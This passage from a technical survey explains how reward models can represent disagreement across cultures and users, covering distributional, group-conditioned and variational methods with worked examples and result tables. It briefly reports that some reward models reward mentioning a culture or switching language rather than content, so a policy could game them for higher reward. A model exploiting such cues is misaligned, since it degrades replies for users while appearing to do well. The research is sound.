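The first term is the variation in mean score from one reply to another, and the second is the average variance within a single reply's distribution. An r² of 1 means the text accounts for all the variation in scores, while an r² of 0.53 means hidden context accounts for 47% of it. The spread within a reply's distribution represents disagreement rather than a shortage of data, so it should remain even with unlimited comparisons.

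The first test of DPL used synthetic data in which each option was a number from 0 to 1. Up to 0.8, an option's utility equalled its number. Above 0.8, its utility was either twice its number or zero, depending on a hidden coin toss. The option at 0.9 therefore has an expected utility of 0.9 but a Borda count of only 0.50, lower than the 0.60 of the option at 0.5. Standard training produced scores that followed the Borda count. DPL gave wide distributions to the options above 0.8, where utility depended on the coin toss.

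### An early test with two objectives

The main experiment, from 2023, mixed two objectives rather than two cultures. Annotators were instructed to choose the more helpful of two replies in one part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, and the less harmful one in the other. Merging the two parts without recording which instruction annotators followed makes that instruction hidden context.

At first the merged data made a poor test. Most requests in the harmlessness part were attempts to elicit harmful behaviour, so a reward model could guess the instruction from the request. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data according to the opposite objective. When GPT-3.5 used the same objective as the original annotators, it agreed with them 63% of the time. They then trained reward models based on Llama-2-7B and obtained these values of r²:

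| Training data | Mean-and-variance DPL | Categorical DPL |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmless only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions of DPL gave the combined data the lowest value without using any labels for the objective. The absolute values are less meaningful, because the two versions produced very different ones for the same data.

The researchers also tested how the reward models scored replies to users who were trying to get round a chatbot's safety training, using 187 pairs of one safe and one unsafe reply. To check usefulness, they measured how often each model picked the reply that people had found more helpful for ordinary requests.

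| Reward model | Prefers the unsafe reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpful data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmless data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, combined data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL, mean score | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL, 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical DPL, mean score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical DPL, 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

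The 1% quantile is the score that only 1% of a reply's distribution falls below. Using it penalises a reply with a wide distribution, even if its average is high. With the categorical model, this reduced the preference for unsafe replies to 13% (25 items), from 25% (47 items) with standard training, but lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two points. The whole improvement came from using the quantile, since with mean scores both DPL models preferred the unsafe reply more often than the standard model did. The researchers did not use the reward model to tune a chatbot.

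### Knowing that people disagree, but not who

A DPL model trained on comparisons like those in the bereavement example might give wide distributions to both the secular and the spiritual reply. A developer could then have the assistant ask what kind of comfort the user wants. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend that people examine such cases. But the distribution does not link the spiritual reply's high scores to religious users, so it cannot help the assistant give each person the reply they would choose. The assistant would need a group label or, as in VPL, a few of the user's own choices.

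The flag is also less specific than it looks. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove that one cannot tell from anonymous forced choices why a vote is split. A 50–50 result could come from two camps that always choose differently, from one population in which everybody wavers, or from people with no preference who pick at random because they cannot abstain. All three produce the same data, however many people take part.

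Asking the same person the same question twice separates lasting disagreement from wavering. In the bereavement example, two people chosen at random disagree 38% of the time (2 × 0.74 × 0.26), while one person asked twice changes their answer 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). If everybody chose the secular reply with probability 0.74, both figures would be 38%. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the gap between these rates, 20 points here, measures only the lasting differences between people. Letting people abstain shows how many have no preference. The paper tests these measures only on simulated data. Real annotators who remember their first answer would make disagreement look more lasting than it is.

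DPL works without such repeats by making assumptions about how scores vary. Both DPL losses treat the two scores in a comparison as independent draws, as if a different person had judged each reply, and this assumption fits cultural disagreement badly. Religious and secular annotators may value prayers very differently and still agree on which of two prayers is better when one is much better written. If each prayer's score has a standard deviation of 3, the means must be about 7 apart for the model to predict 95% agreement. The model could also fit that result by shrinking both spreads, which would hide how much people differ about prayers. Siththaranjan and colleagues leave open the conditions under which DPL estimates the distribution accurately.

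A normal distribution also has only one peak. If 80% of people value a reply at 8 and 20% at 2, the matching normal distribution peaks at 6.8, a score nobody gave. The categorical version can have two peaks, but only on its fixed grid of scores. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps to produce one possible score. Repeating this many times builds up a distribution of any shape. Wang and colleagues compared the model's outputs with repeated human ratings and found more distinct peaks where people disagreed more. When the training data contain only comparisons, however, they have to invent target scores, a fixed distance apart, for the chosen and rejected replies. Two peaks could then simply mean that similar replies sometimes won and sometimes lost.

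### Fixing the scale with anchor labels

Even if people's scores do follow normal distributions, pairwise choices cannot determine both the means and the variances. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove this from the formula for the predicted choice, which depends only on

(μ(y₁) − μ(y₂)) / √(s(y₁)² + s(y₂)²).

Adding the same constant to every mean leaves the numerator unchanged. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number scales the numerator and denominator equally, so the ratio stays the same. In the bereavement example, a 74% vote requires a ratio of 0.64. A gap of 0.64 with a combined standard deviation of 1 fits the vote exactly, and so does a gap of 6.4 with a combined standard deviation of 10. Bradley–Terry models avoid the scaling problem because they fix the amount of noise in advance.

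Neither change alters the order of low-quantile scores among replies to the same prompt, so the safety result above does not depend on the scale. Flagging disputed topics does depend on it, because that means comparing spreads across prompts. Annotators only compare replies to the same prompt, so the scale could differ between prompts without affecting any prediction. A developer who wanted to know whether people disagree more about bereavement than about table manners might be comparing spreads in different units. The r² measure has the same weakness because it combines means and variances from many prompts.

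Fang and colleagues' remedy is to add two yes-or-no labels for individual replies. These anchor labels record whether a reply's quality reaches a lower threshold t₁ and a higher threshold t₂, which might stand for "acceptable" and "good". If q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of a yes, then

q₁ = Φ((μ − t₁)/s) and q₂ = Φ((μ − t₂)/s).

These are two equations with two unknowns. Let a₁ and a₂ be the points at which Φ equals q₁ and q₂. Then

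s = (t₂ − t₁)/(a₁ − a₂) and μ = t₁ + s·a₁.

For example, with thresholds at 0 and 1, a reply that 84% of people find acceptable and 50% find good has an a₁ of 1 and an a₂ of 0, which gives a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If only 60% find another reply acceptable but 50% still find it good, a₁ is 0.25, so the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is about 4. The spreads are comparable across prompts because every prompt uses the same thresholds.

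In simulations with known true values, the model with anchors recovered both the means and the standard deviations, which models trained on preferences alone did not. It still outperformed the ordinary Gaussian model when the researchers corrupted 40% of the anchor labels.

They also trained Llama 3 models on four datasets in which annotators or AI judges often disagreed. Without anchors, the learned standard deviation was strongly correlated with the mean, so it added little information beyond the mean. Anchors weakened that correlation and improved accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better reply. For a 3-billion-parameter model trained on the MultiPref dataset, accuracy rose from 73% to between 78% and 82%, depending on the source of the anchors. Results on another benchmark, PPE-P, were less consistent. With one anchor source, the MultiPref model scored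 58.2%, compared with 59.3% for plain Bradley–Terry.

Fang and colleagues made the anchor labels in these tests by scoring each reply with an existing reward model or an AI judge and recording whether the score passed two cut-offs. The baselines did not receive these labels, so some of the gain in accuracy may come from imitating a stronger model. A single judge's scores also contain no disagreement between people, so measuring cultural disagreement this way would require anchor labels from human raters of varied backgrounds.

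### What cautious scoring does to a culturally divisive reply

In the safety experiment, using the low quantile meant that a bad harmlessness label was nearly enough to rule out a reply, which is what a developer would want there. A cultural dispute can produce the same statistical pattern when one group values a reply that another rejects. Suppose the two groups in the bereavement example value three possible replies as follows, on a scale from 0 to 10. The last column is the 1% quantile of a normal distribution, which is the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations.

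| Reply | Group A (80%) | Group B (20%) | Mean | Standard deviation | 1% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secular | 8 | 2 | 6.8 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Spiritual | 2 | 8 | 3.2 | 2.4 | −2.4 |
| Vague | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 0 | 5.0 |

Scoring by the mean selects the secular reply, and cautious scoring selects the vague one. Compared with the secular reply, the vague one gives group B three more points and group A three fewer, and the average falls from 6.8 to 5. Neither group gets the 8 that a reply suited to it would score. With these values, cautious scoring would still select the vague reply if group B made up only 5% of the population.

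The spiritual reply comes last under either rule, and stronger support from group B would lower its cautious score. If group B valued it at 10 instead of 8, its mean would rise by 0.4, but its standard deviation would rise by 0.8 and its 1% quantile would fall to −3.8. Under the categorical version of DPL, the 1% quantile would stay at group A's value of 2, so group B's extra support would not lower the reply's score, but no amount of support from group B could raise it either. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues more generally that alignment methods designed for diversity can still be non-plural if they reduce several acceptable alternatives to one target.

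Caution does not always lower average satisfaction. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, use it to choose among replies that a model has already written. They score each reply as

−(1/β) · ln( average of exp(−β · rating) ),

which gives more weight to low ratings as β grows. Their most successful version takes the replies whose scores are close to the best and picks the one on which the ratings vary least. They used separate sets of raters for choosing replies and for evaluating them. Compared with choosing the reply with the highest estimated mean, the average human rating rose from 7.56 to 8.08. On the fifth of prompts with the most disagreement, it rose from 7.62 to 8.34. Part of the explanation may be statistical, since a small number of ratings gives a less reliable average for a controversial reply than for an uncontroversial one.

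The prompts came from MT-Bench, a general test of chatbots. The averages pool all the raters, so they can rise even if a minority loses a reply it valued. Zou and colleagues leave for future work the option of varying the degree of caution by the user's group.

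## Reward models that take the group as an input

A distribution of scores can show a developer that people disagree about the spiritual reply, but not which users would want it. A group-conditioned reward model takes the user's group as an input, along with the prompt and the reply, so its score can differ by group. Developers can state the group in the prompt, provide a sample of the group's known answers, or train a separate model for each group.

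### What the extra input has to do

The reward becomes r(x, y, g), where g stands for the group, and the Bradley–Terry formula now applies within each group:

P(a member of g chooses y₁ over y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁, g) − r(x, y₂, g) ).

In the bereavement example, each group gets its own reward gap instead of the pooled one. The average log loss falls from 0.57 to 0.33, the lowest possible for a model whose only information about a person is their group. A policy tuned against this reward can give the two groups different replies, though tuning still exaggerates each group's majority preference.

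Giving a reward model the user's group helps only if it changes the difference between two replies' scores. If the model adds two points to every reply's score when the user is Chilean, that difference stays the same and the model has learned nothing useful. To learn more than that, it needs training pairs in which the preferred reply depends on the user's group.

### Naming the group in the prompt

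The simplest way to supply g is to include it in the reward model's input text. *ComPO* (2024) tested this on Reddit communities by comparing a reward model that received the name of the forum each question came from with one that did not. The model that received the name was more accurate overall at predicting which reply the community preferred. Some forums showed no improvement, perhaps because the name was redundant there.

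A model can also receive the label and make too little use of it. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) found this in existing models and built datasets of "preference reversals" to test for it. Each reversal presents the same prompt and pair of replies in two contexts, and the better reply changes with the context. A model that ignores the context must get one of the two cases wrong. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on context-dependent preferences used context better than Llama 3 70B and GPT-4 Turbo. The bereavement prompt, labelled once for group A and once for group B, would be a preference reversal.

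*CRISP* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to 19 cultures. The researchers collected 1,636 written norms from existing datasets, and language-model agents turned these into 4,192 social situations that imply a norm without stating it. The reward model takes the culture, the situation and a proposed answer as input. To test it, the researchers had language models write 16 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. On CultureForest, a benchmark from another team, randomly chosen answers scored 56.9 and those chosen with the 4-billion-parameter reward model scored 60.2. All seven general-purpose reward models tested, the largest with 70 billion parameters, chose answers that scored worse than random ones.

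The preferences used to train this model came from an AI judge, not from members of the 19 cultures. The judge read the relevant norm and scored candidate answers, and the researchers turned its scores into preference pairs. The judge agreed with human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. But the reward model still learned whether an answer follows a recorded norm, and its training data contain no information about how many people in the culture would want such an answer.

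A label also requires the model to infer what the group wants. *Group Preference Alignment* (Mondal, Stokes and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a language model to extract a written list of differences between two groups from real chat logs. It then adds the list to the prompt or uses it to generate training data for each group. The groups are experts and novices, and the method adapts the policy rather than a reward model. If two groups do not differ on some kind of request, the list for it is empty and the model treats them alike, which would suit cultural groups too.

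### When the reward model never trained with the label

A developer could try to skip the training by adding a group's name to the prompt of an existing reward model. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) tested this on open reward models, with most of the data gathered in the third quarter of 2024. The test used OpinionQA, a set of American survey questions with answers from 60 demographic groups. Elle treated each answer option as a reply and converted a model's rewards into shares, where an option's share is exp(its reward) divided by the sum of exp(reward) over all the options. Elle then measured how close these shares were to each group's real answers.

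When the prompt named no group, the seven models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but the order of groups from best to worst matched tended to be similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education.

Elle then tried three prompts that named a group: a survey question with its answer, a first-person description, and an instruction to answer as a member of the group. The effects were statistically detectable but tiny, with effect sizes of 0.06, 0.09 and 0.15. Most models matched a group's answers better without the prompt. This is unsurprising, because the models' training had not taught them that a group's name could change which reply is preferred.

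Naming a group can also trigger a model's associations with that group, which may have little to do with its members' preferences. StereoSet, another test in the audit, offers a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and an irrelevant continuation of a sentence. One item describes an Arab man from the Middle East, and the options include calling him a pacifist and calling him probably a terrorist. One of the seven models, UltraRM, favoured the stereotyped option across all the demographic groups, while several others showed no clear preference. Elle repeated the test on five models with a group named in the prompt. Two became more likely to reward stereotyped text, one became less likely, and two barely changed.

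### Surface cues and a remedy

The reward models in that audit are old, but newer ones can also respond more to signs of a culture than to its content. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025, a different team from Zhang and colleagues at Meta) introduced a benchmark called CARB to test this. Its 8,576 items cover ten cultures, each identified by its language, so "Spanish" covers both Spain and Mexico and "Arabic" covers Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Jordan. Each item has one suitable reply and three that language models wrote after receiving information about the wrong culture. Guessing would score 25%, and the best model, Qwen3-235B, scored 76.5%. Questions about values were the hardest.

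The researchers then edited suitable replies to see what changed the scores of ten reward models. One reply, written in Chinese, explains that Chinese people value collectivism and harmony. The first edit changed the meaning by replacing collectivism with individualism but kept the word "Chinese". The other three kept the meaning but removed the word "Chinese", translated the reply into Spanish, or rephrased it.

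If a reward model's scores reflect the content, they should change a lot after the first edit and hardly at all after the others. Of the ten models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.3 70B behaved this way, and the other seven showed the opposite pattern. A policy tuned against one of those seven could get a higher reward by mentioning the culture or switching language, without making its responses more suitable for anyone.

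The team's remedy, Think-as-Locals, applies to generative reward models, which are language models that write out a verdict instead of producing a number. The model first writes the criteria that someone from the culture would apply, then picks a reply. During reinforcement learning, it receives +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. A second reward measures how much the written criteria raise the probability of the correct verdict.

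Think-as-Locals raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of CARB from 62.6% to 78.8%, above the 76.0% of the much larger Qwen3-235B. Most of the gain may come from the training data. Retraining RM-R1, a rival reasoning method, on the same data raised the accuracy of its 7-billion-parameter model from 54.6% to 75.5%, about three points below Think-as-Locals. Think-as-Locals did also make the scores less sensitive to surface edits and more sensitive to changes in meaning.

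CARB tests knowledge about a culture more than the preferences of the people in it. The reply about collectivism counts as suitable whoever is asking, so a reward model could get every item right and still misjudge which reply a Chinese user with individualist values would prefer.

### Showing the model some of the group's answers

Another approach gives the model evidence of a group's preferences, so it doesn't need the group's name. *Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) adds a small network to a language model and trains that network to predict a group's preferences from a few examples. Despite its name, the method is unrelated to group-robust preference optimisation.

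Its data are points (eᵢ, sᵢ), where eᵢ is an embedding of a question together with one possible answer, and sᵢ is the share of the group that gave that answer. An embedding is the list of numbers with which the language model represents a text. In GlobalOpinionQA, for instance, 78% of Argentinians approved of the United States restoring diplomatic relations with Cuba, 8% disapproved, and 14% did not know or refused to answer. That question gives three points for Argentina, with shares of 0.78, 0.08 and 0.14.

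The network learns by meta-learning, which means practising adaptation on many groups so that it can later adapt to a new one. Each training round picks a group at random and divides its points into context points and target points, keeping all the answers to one question on the same side. The network sees the embeddings and shares of the context points, but only the embeddings of the target points. It then predicts the missing shares, and training adjusts its parameters to maximise

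Σ ln p( sᵢ | eᵢ, context points ),

where the sum runs over the target points. The number of context points varies from round to round, so the network learns to work with different amounts of evidence. It has no information about the order of the context points, since a group's preferences do not depend on which question came first. Each target can draw on the context points but not on the other targets.

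For a new group, a developer gives the network some of the group's known answers as context, and the network predicts the rest without further training. The context replaces g, so the group does not have to be in the training data.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on survey answers from 14 countries and 22 American demographic groups, training on 40%, 60% or 80% of the groups and testing on the rest. With 15 or 20 context examples, the method's predictions beat the next-best method's by 8.4% on average for countries and 7.1% for the American groups. A separate reward model for each group, trained on the same few examples, did worse than ordinary supervised fine-tuning, perhaps because it overfitted. The test on unseen countries was not always demanding, because a held-out country could closely resemble one in the training set. The 14 included Australia and New Zealand, the United States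 and Canada, and Brazil and Argentina.

In the tests on American groups, adding a description of the group to the network's input lowered the similarity score in all three splits, including from 0.946 to 0.926 when 80% of the groups were in training. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the network, unlike a language model, lacks the general knowledge needed to interpret the description of an unfamiliar group.

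The method needs more data than "a few examples" suggests. Each context point gives the share of a whole group that chose an answer, so collecting fifteen of them requires a survey. National pollsters have already surveyed Nigeria and Japan, but a migrant community or a small religious minority may have no such figures. The tests also used only multiple-choice questions. Zhao and colleagues describe how the network could compare two chatbot replies, but did not test this. They also tried the method on individuals, using 40% of each person's answers to predict the other 60%, and it again beat the alternatives.

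### A separate model for each country

If a country has enough preference pairs, a developer can fine-tune a reward model on those pairs alone, and g then simply selects which model to use. But much of what Chileans want from a chatbot is what everyone wants, so many of the pairs repeat what a general reward model already knows. Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, try to pick out the rest by comparing each person's choice with the scores of a "global" reward model trained on broad preference data. Their method has four steps:

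1. Score both replies with the global model and compute p = σ(r_glo(chosen) − r_glo(rejected)), the probability it gives to the choice the person made.
2. Keep the pair only if p is below a threshold τ. With τ = 0.5, the surviving pairs are those on which the person and the global model disagree. The tuned version uses τ = 0.7, which also keeps pairs on which they mildly agree.
3. Give each surviving pair the weight W = min( exp( (r_glo(chosen) − r_glo(rejected))/β ), 1 ). Here β sets how sharply the weight falls as disagreement grows, and has nothing to do with the β in the KL penalty.
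4. Fine-tune a copy of the global model on these pairs, multiplying each pair's log loss by its weight.

One South African in the PRISM data asked whether rich people control the government, and gave 93 points to a reply that called it a complex topic and 80 to one that said certain wealthy people have significant influence. The global model scored the two replies at −0.34 and 1.06, a difference of −1.40, so p is 0.20 and the filter keeps the pair. With β = 1, the pair's weight is exp(−1.40), or 0.25. In another pair, a South African preferred one of two poems about family, and the global model scored it only 0.28 below the other. That pair gets a weight of about 0.75, three times as much.

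Oh and colleagues tested the method on PRISM participants from Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. They left out Britain and the United States, which they treated as representing majority opinion. In each country they trained on 85% of the participants and tested on the rest, so the test measures how well the method predicts the choices of new people. The global model was a small one from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. The table shows how often each version gave the higher score to the reply the person chose, averaged over the seven countries. The middle column can be calculated from the other two.

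| Reward model | All pairs | Person and global model agree | Person and global model disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global model, unchanged | 58.6% | 100% | 0% |
| Plain tuning on the country's pairs | 62.1% | 87% | 27% |
| Filter only | 46.9% | 36% | 63% |
| Weights only | 61.1% | 92% | 18% |
| Filter and weights, untuned | 62.7% | 78% | 41% |
| Filter and weights, tuned | 63.4% | 88% | 29% |

The tuned method beat plain country tuning by 1.3 points on average. Its selection of pairs mattered, since it did about 3.5 points better than keeping the same number of pairs at random. But the tuned version's settings, τ = 0.7 and β = 1.1, are also the values that did best when the researchers varied each setting on the same evaluation data, so 63.4% may slightly overstate the method's performance.

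The largest gain was in Mexico, from 60.9% with plain tuning to 67.7% with the untuned version, though the tuned version reached only 63.4%. The published percentages imply that Mexico's test set had 122 pairs, so a gain of nearly 7 points is about eight pairs. Those pairs also came from very few people, since holding out 15% of participants in a country with 25 leaves about four for the test.

With a larger global model, Tülu 3 8B, the advantage almost disappeared. Plain country tuning averaged 62.9%, weighting alone 63.0%, and the full method 61.8% even after tuning. Tülu 3 scored 62.6% with no country data, slightly more than the OpenAssistant model did after plain country tuning. Much of what the smaller model gained from Mexican or Chilean data may therefore have been a general ability to recognise good replies, which the larger model already had.

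The results on GlobalOpinionQA look stronger. The similarity between the rewards and people's answers rose from about 83 to 92 or 93 out of 100 for Chile, Mexico and Canada, though it fell slightly for Australia. The four-country average was 89.7, compared with 83.0 for the global model and 83.3 for Group Preference Optimization. But Oh and colleagues reported only countries where their method had already done best on PRISM, and did not compare it with plain country tuning. The measure also gives high scores to models that hardly distinguish between answers. On the question about Cuba, 54% of Mexicans approved, 24% disapproved and 22% gave no opinion, and a model that rewarded all three options equally would score above 80.

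### Balance or assimilation

When a person's choice goes against the global model, the tuned method matches the person's choice only 29% of the time. Oh and colleagues regard this as balance, arguing that the further a choice departs from a strong consensus, the more likely it is to be a mistake or a careless rating. The replies they found most extreme included one that ended in stray computer code and a rambling one full of profanity. They also want a country's model to keep widely shared knowledge and values, and warn that cultural alignment could otherwise entrench harmful content. They point out that a high score on pairs where people's choices go against the global model may be a bad sign. The filter-only model, for example, matches people's choices on 63% of those pairs but does worse than chance overall. The tuned method is also no less faithful to the country than plain tuning, which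 scores 27%.

The case that this is assimilation starts from the formula for the weight. Suppose many people from one country compare the same two replies. A share q choose y₁, while the global model favours y₂ by a reward gap of d. With weighting alone and β = 1, each choice of y₁ counts for exp(−d) and each choice of y₂ counts for 1. The weighted loss is then lowest when the learned gap in favour of y₁ is

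ln( q/(1 − q) ) − d.

The new model's gap is the country's own gap minus the global model's. If group B in the bereavement example were a country, its own gap in favour of the spiritual reply would be 2.20. Subtracting a global model's pooled gap of 1.05 would leave 1.15, so the new model would predict that 76% of group B choose the spiritual reply, when 90% do. A global model that had learned only from group A would reduce the gap to zero. However many people take part, the new model favours the reply that most of the country prefers only if that majority is larger than the global model predicts.

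The filter has the opposite bias. Where the global model strongly favours y₂, the filter removes everyone who agreed with it and keeps everyone who chose y₁. The training data then look unanimous for y₁, even if only one person in ten chose it. This probably explains why the filter does badly on its own. When the two steps are combined, their biases offset each other, and τ and β determine which bias has more influence.

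The weight also depends only on the size of a disagreement, so a preference for a warmer tone may keep nearly its full weight while a deep moral difference may keep almost none. Oh and colleagues found that the pairs their method emphasised often concerned tone, style or depth of explanation.

Sometimes the global model is wrong. One Canadian asked whether it was too late in life to start learning Japanese. One reply started to answer the question, while the other began "I am 58 and have always wanted to learn a new language", as if the chatbot were the person asking. The Canadian preferred the first, but the global model scored the second 6.25 points higher. There was nothing particularly Canadian about this sensible choice, and with β = 1 the method gives it a weight of only 0.002, which nearly discards it.

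The model could have been more faithful to the country with little loss of accuracy. The untuned version agreed with people on 41% of the disputed pairs, and its overall accuracy was only 0.7 points lower than the tuned version's. In Mexico, it agreed with people on 55% of those pairs and had the highest overall accuracy of any version. Choosing settings by overall accuracy also favours the global model, because people agreed with that model on 59% of the disputed pairs.

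The right figure for the disputed pairs depends on why people disagree with the global model. A good country model should match the choice of the person in the data if 90% of their country would choose the same way. If only 40% would, it should match the global model's choice, even though that is wrong for the 40%. PRISM's data cannot distinguish these cases because each prompt has a single rater, so a disagreement attributed to Chile comes from one Chilean. Oh and colleagues caution against reading the disputed pairs as authentic cultural values. Distinguishing the cases would require several people from the same country to judge the same replies. Community Alignment has such repeated judgements, but none of its five countries is among these seven.

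## Reward models that infer a user's preferences from a few choices

A reward model can also use a person's own choices instead of their country. In variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, a new user chooses between a few pairs of replies. A neural network turns those choices into a list of numbers, which the reward model takes as input in place of a group label. For a Chilean whose tastes are unusual in Chile, the model would then score replies based on that person's own choices. The training data must record which comparisons came from the same person, but not who that person is.

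### A hidden vector for each user

The list of numbers is a hidden vector, z. Nobody observes it or decides in advance what its entries stand for. Training gives them whatever meaning helps to predict people's choices. The reward becomes r(x, y, z), and the Bradley–Terry formula applies to each user separately:

P(a user with vector z chooses y₁ over y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁, z) − r(x, y₂, z) ).

In the bereavement example, one number, z, would be enough to describe a user's preference. Suppose the reward gap in favour of the spiritual reply is 2.2 × z. A user with z = 1 chooses that reply 90% of the time, like group B, and a user with z = −1 chooses it 10% of the time, like group A. A user with z = 0.3 chooses it 66% of the time, which neither group label could represent.

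Inferring z exactly would require going through every possible vector, checking how well each explains the user's choices, and weighting the results by how common such vectors are. This is not feasible for the vectors in the language experiments, which had 512 or 1,024 entries. Variational inference instead trains a network, the encoder, to approximate the result. The encoder takes the user's labelled pairs C and outputs a mean and a variance for each entry of z, which together define a Gaussian distribution, q(z|C). The mean is the best estimate of the user's vector, and the variance shows how uncertain that estimate is. The distribution should be wide for a user who has answered only one question or whose answers conflict.

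For text, a language model converts each prompt and reply into an embedding. A small network combines the embeddings of the chosen and rejected replies in each pair, and an attention layer merges all the pairs into one mean and one variance. To score a new reply, VPL draws z from the resulting distribution, attaches it to the reply's embedding, and passes both to another small network that outputs the reward.

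Training adjusts the encoder and the reward model together. The goal is to maximise, averaged over users and their comparisons,

average of ln σ( r(x, y⁺, z) − r(x, y⁻, z) ) over z drawn from q(z|C), minus β · KL( q(z|C) ‖ p(z) ).

The average on the left measures fit. It is the usual log loss with the sign reversed, and it is high when the encoder's estimate helps the reward model predict what the user chose. The KL term measures how far that estimate has moved from the prior p(z), which describes a user about whom nothing is known. The prior is usually a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For a single entry of z with mean m and standard deviation s, the KL divergence from it is

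½ ( m² + s² − 1 − ln s² ).

This penalty is 0 when the estimate equals the prior, and about 2.3 when m = 2 and s = 0.5. An entry therefore moves away from zero only when the improvement in fit outweighs the penalty. Without it, the encoder could give each user an arbitrary, very precise vector that in effect memorised their answers. The penalty tends to place users who choose alike close together, so a new user's vector lands in a region where the reward model has been trained. β sets the strength of the penalty and is separate from the β used in tuning a policy. When β = 1, the whole expression is a lower bound on the log probability of the users' choices, so maximising it is a reasonable substitute for the exact calculation.

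A policy can also take z as an input. During training, it receives vectors drawn from the prior and learns to earn a high reward for each. A new user's answers then determine z, and the policy adapts to that user without further training.

### Putting users' rewards on one scale

Training one policy for many vectors is a problem when the scale of the rewards differs between users. If one reply's reward is 5 higher than another's, the model predicts that the user will choose it 99.3% of the time, and a gap of 50 raises that to virtually 100%. A handful of answers is too few to distinguish these cases, so the learned rewards can be ten times larger for one user than for another with the same tastes. Poddar and colleagues found that the scale did vary widely with z. A policy trained on such rewards gains far more by pleasing the user whose rewards are larger.

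Their solution is to replace the raw reward with the average probability that the user would prefer this reply to others:

r′(x, y, z) = average of σ( r(x, y, z) − r(x, y′, z) ) over other replies y′.

The rescaled reward always lies between 0 and 1. If there are only two replies, a gap of 5 between their original rewards becomes 0.99, and a gap of 50 becomes 1. In simulated robot tasks, where Poddar and colleagues had 1,000 stored situations to compare against, policies trained on the rescaled rewards succeeded more often. A chatbot developer would need to generate several replies to each prompt to make such comparisons. Poddar and colleagues did not tune a chatbot, so the fix remains untested on chatbots.

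The new score is in effect a Borda count taken within one user and, like a Borda count across a population, it doesn't measure how strong a preference is. A person who consistently but mildly prefers a formal tone gets the same gap in scores between two replies as a person who finds one of them blasphemous.

### Choosing what to ask

VPL can look for the set of questions with the largest information gain, which is the expected reduction in uncertainty about z after the user answers. A question that every user would answer the same way, such as whether a clear reply is better than a garbled one, gives no information about z.

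Before a user answers any questions, the uncertainty about whether they belong to group A (80%) or group B (20%) is 0.72 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Their answer to the bereavement question removes 0.36 bits on average, or about half. A question that both groups answer the same way removes no uncertainty.

Poddar and colleagues chose questions by sampling many sets of two to eight pairs, running the encoder on every possible combination of answers, and keeping the set whose answers would be most informative. They did this once, after training, so every new user gets the same questions. In a simulated control task, the chosen questions worked as well as about twice as many random ones. Poddar and colleagues suggest using the same procedure for language models but did not test it.

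### The first language results

The language experiments from 2024 used simulated users. Poddar and colleagues started from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored replies for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and how well they followed instructions. They turned each quality into a "user" who always prefers the reply with the higher score on it. These were the accuracies of reward models built on GPT-2:

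| Reward model | Two users | Four users |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 49.8% | 53.5% |
| DPL | 49.6% | 52.9% |
| VPL | 74.8% | 61.5% |

With Llama 2 7B and two users, VPL scored 76.4% and Bradley–Terry 47.2%.

None of these users belonged to a culture, and the design exaggerated the advantage of knowing the user. The two-user dataset contained only the roughly 4,000 pairs on which helpfulness and honesty favoured different replies. The two users therefore always chose opposite replies, and any model that ignored the user would be right about half the time. Each user also chose consistently, so a single answer was in principle enough to tell them apart. In the four-user version, some users gave the same answer to some questions, and VPL's lead over Bradley–Terry shrank from 25 points to 8.

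VPL still beat the other methods when the researchers reversed a quarter of a user's answers at test time. It also matched Bradley–Terry (77.2% against 77.0%) when they trained it on a single simulated user, which left nothing to personalise.

### When the reward model ignores the vector

On harder data, VPL can reduce to an ordinary pooled reward model. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, built much larger versions of the UltraFeedback datasets and trained Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. With four simulated users, VPL scored about 57%, the same as Bradley–Terry. At all three KL weights they tried, VPL had no active units, which are entries of z whose means vary noticeably from user to user.

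Researchers had already seen this failure, called posterior collapse, in other models with hidden vectors. Early in training, the encoder has not yet learned to compress long and ambiguous texts, so z is mostly noise. The reward model predicts better by relying on the text of the reply, which already explains much of what people choose. Once it gives z no weight, moving z away from the prior no longer improves the fit but still incurs the KL penalty, so the encoder drifts towards mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for everyone. z then contains no information, and using it would not improve the reward model's predictions. The design still has an input for the user, so a developer could wrongly think that minorities get their own rewards.

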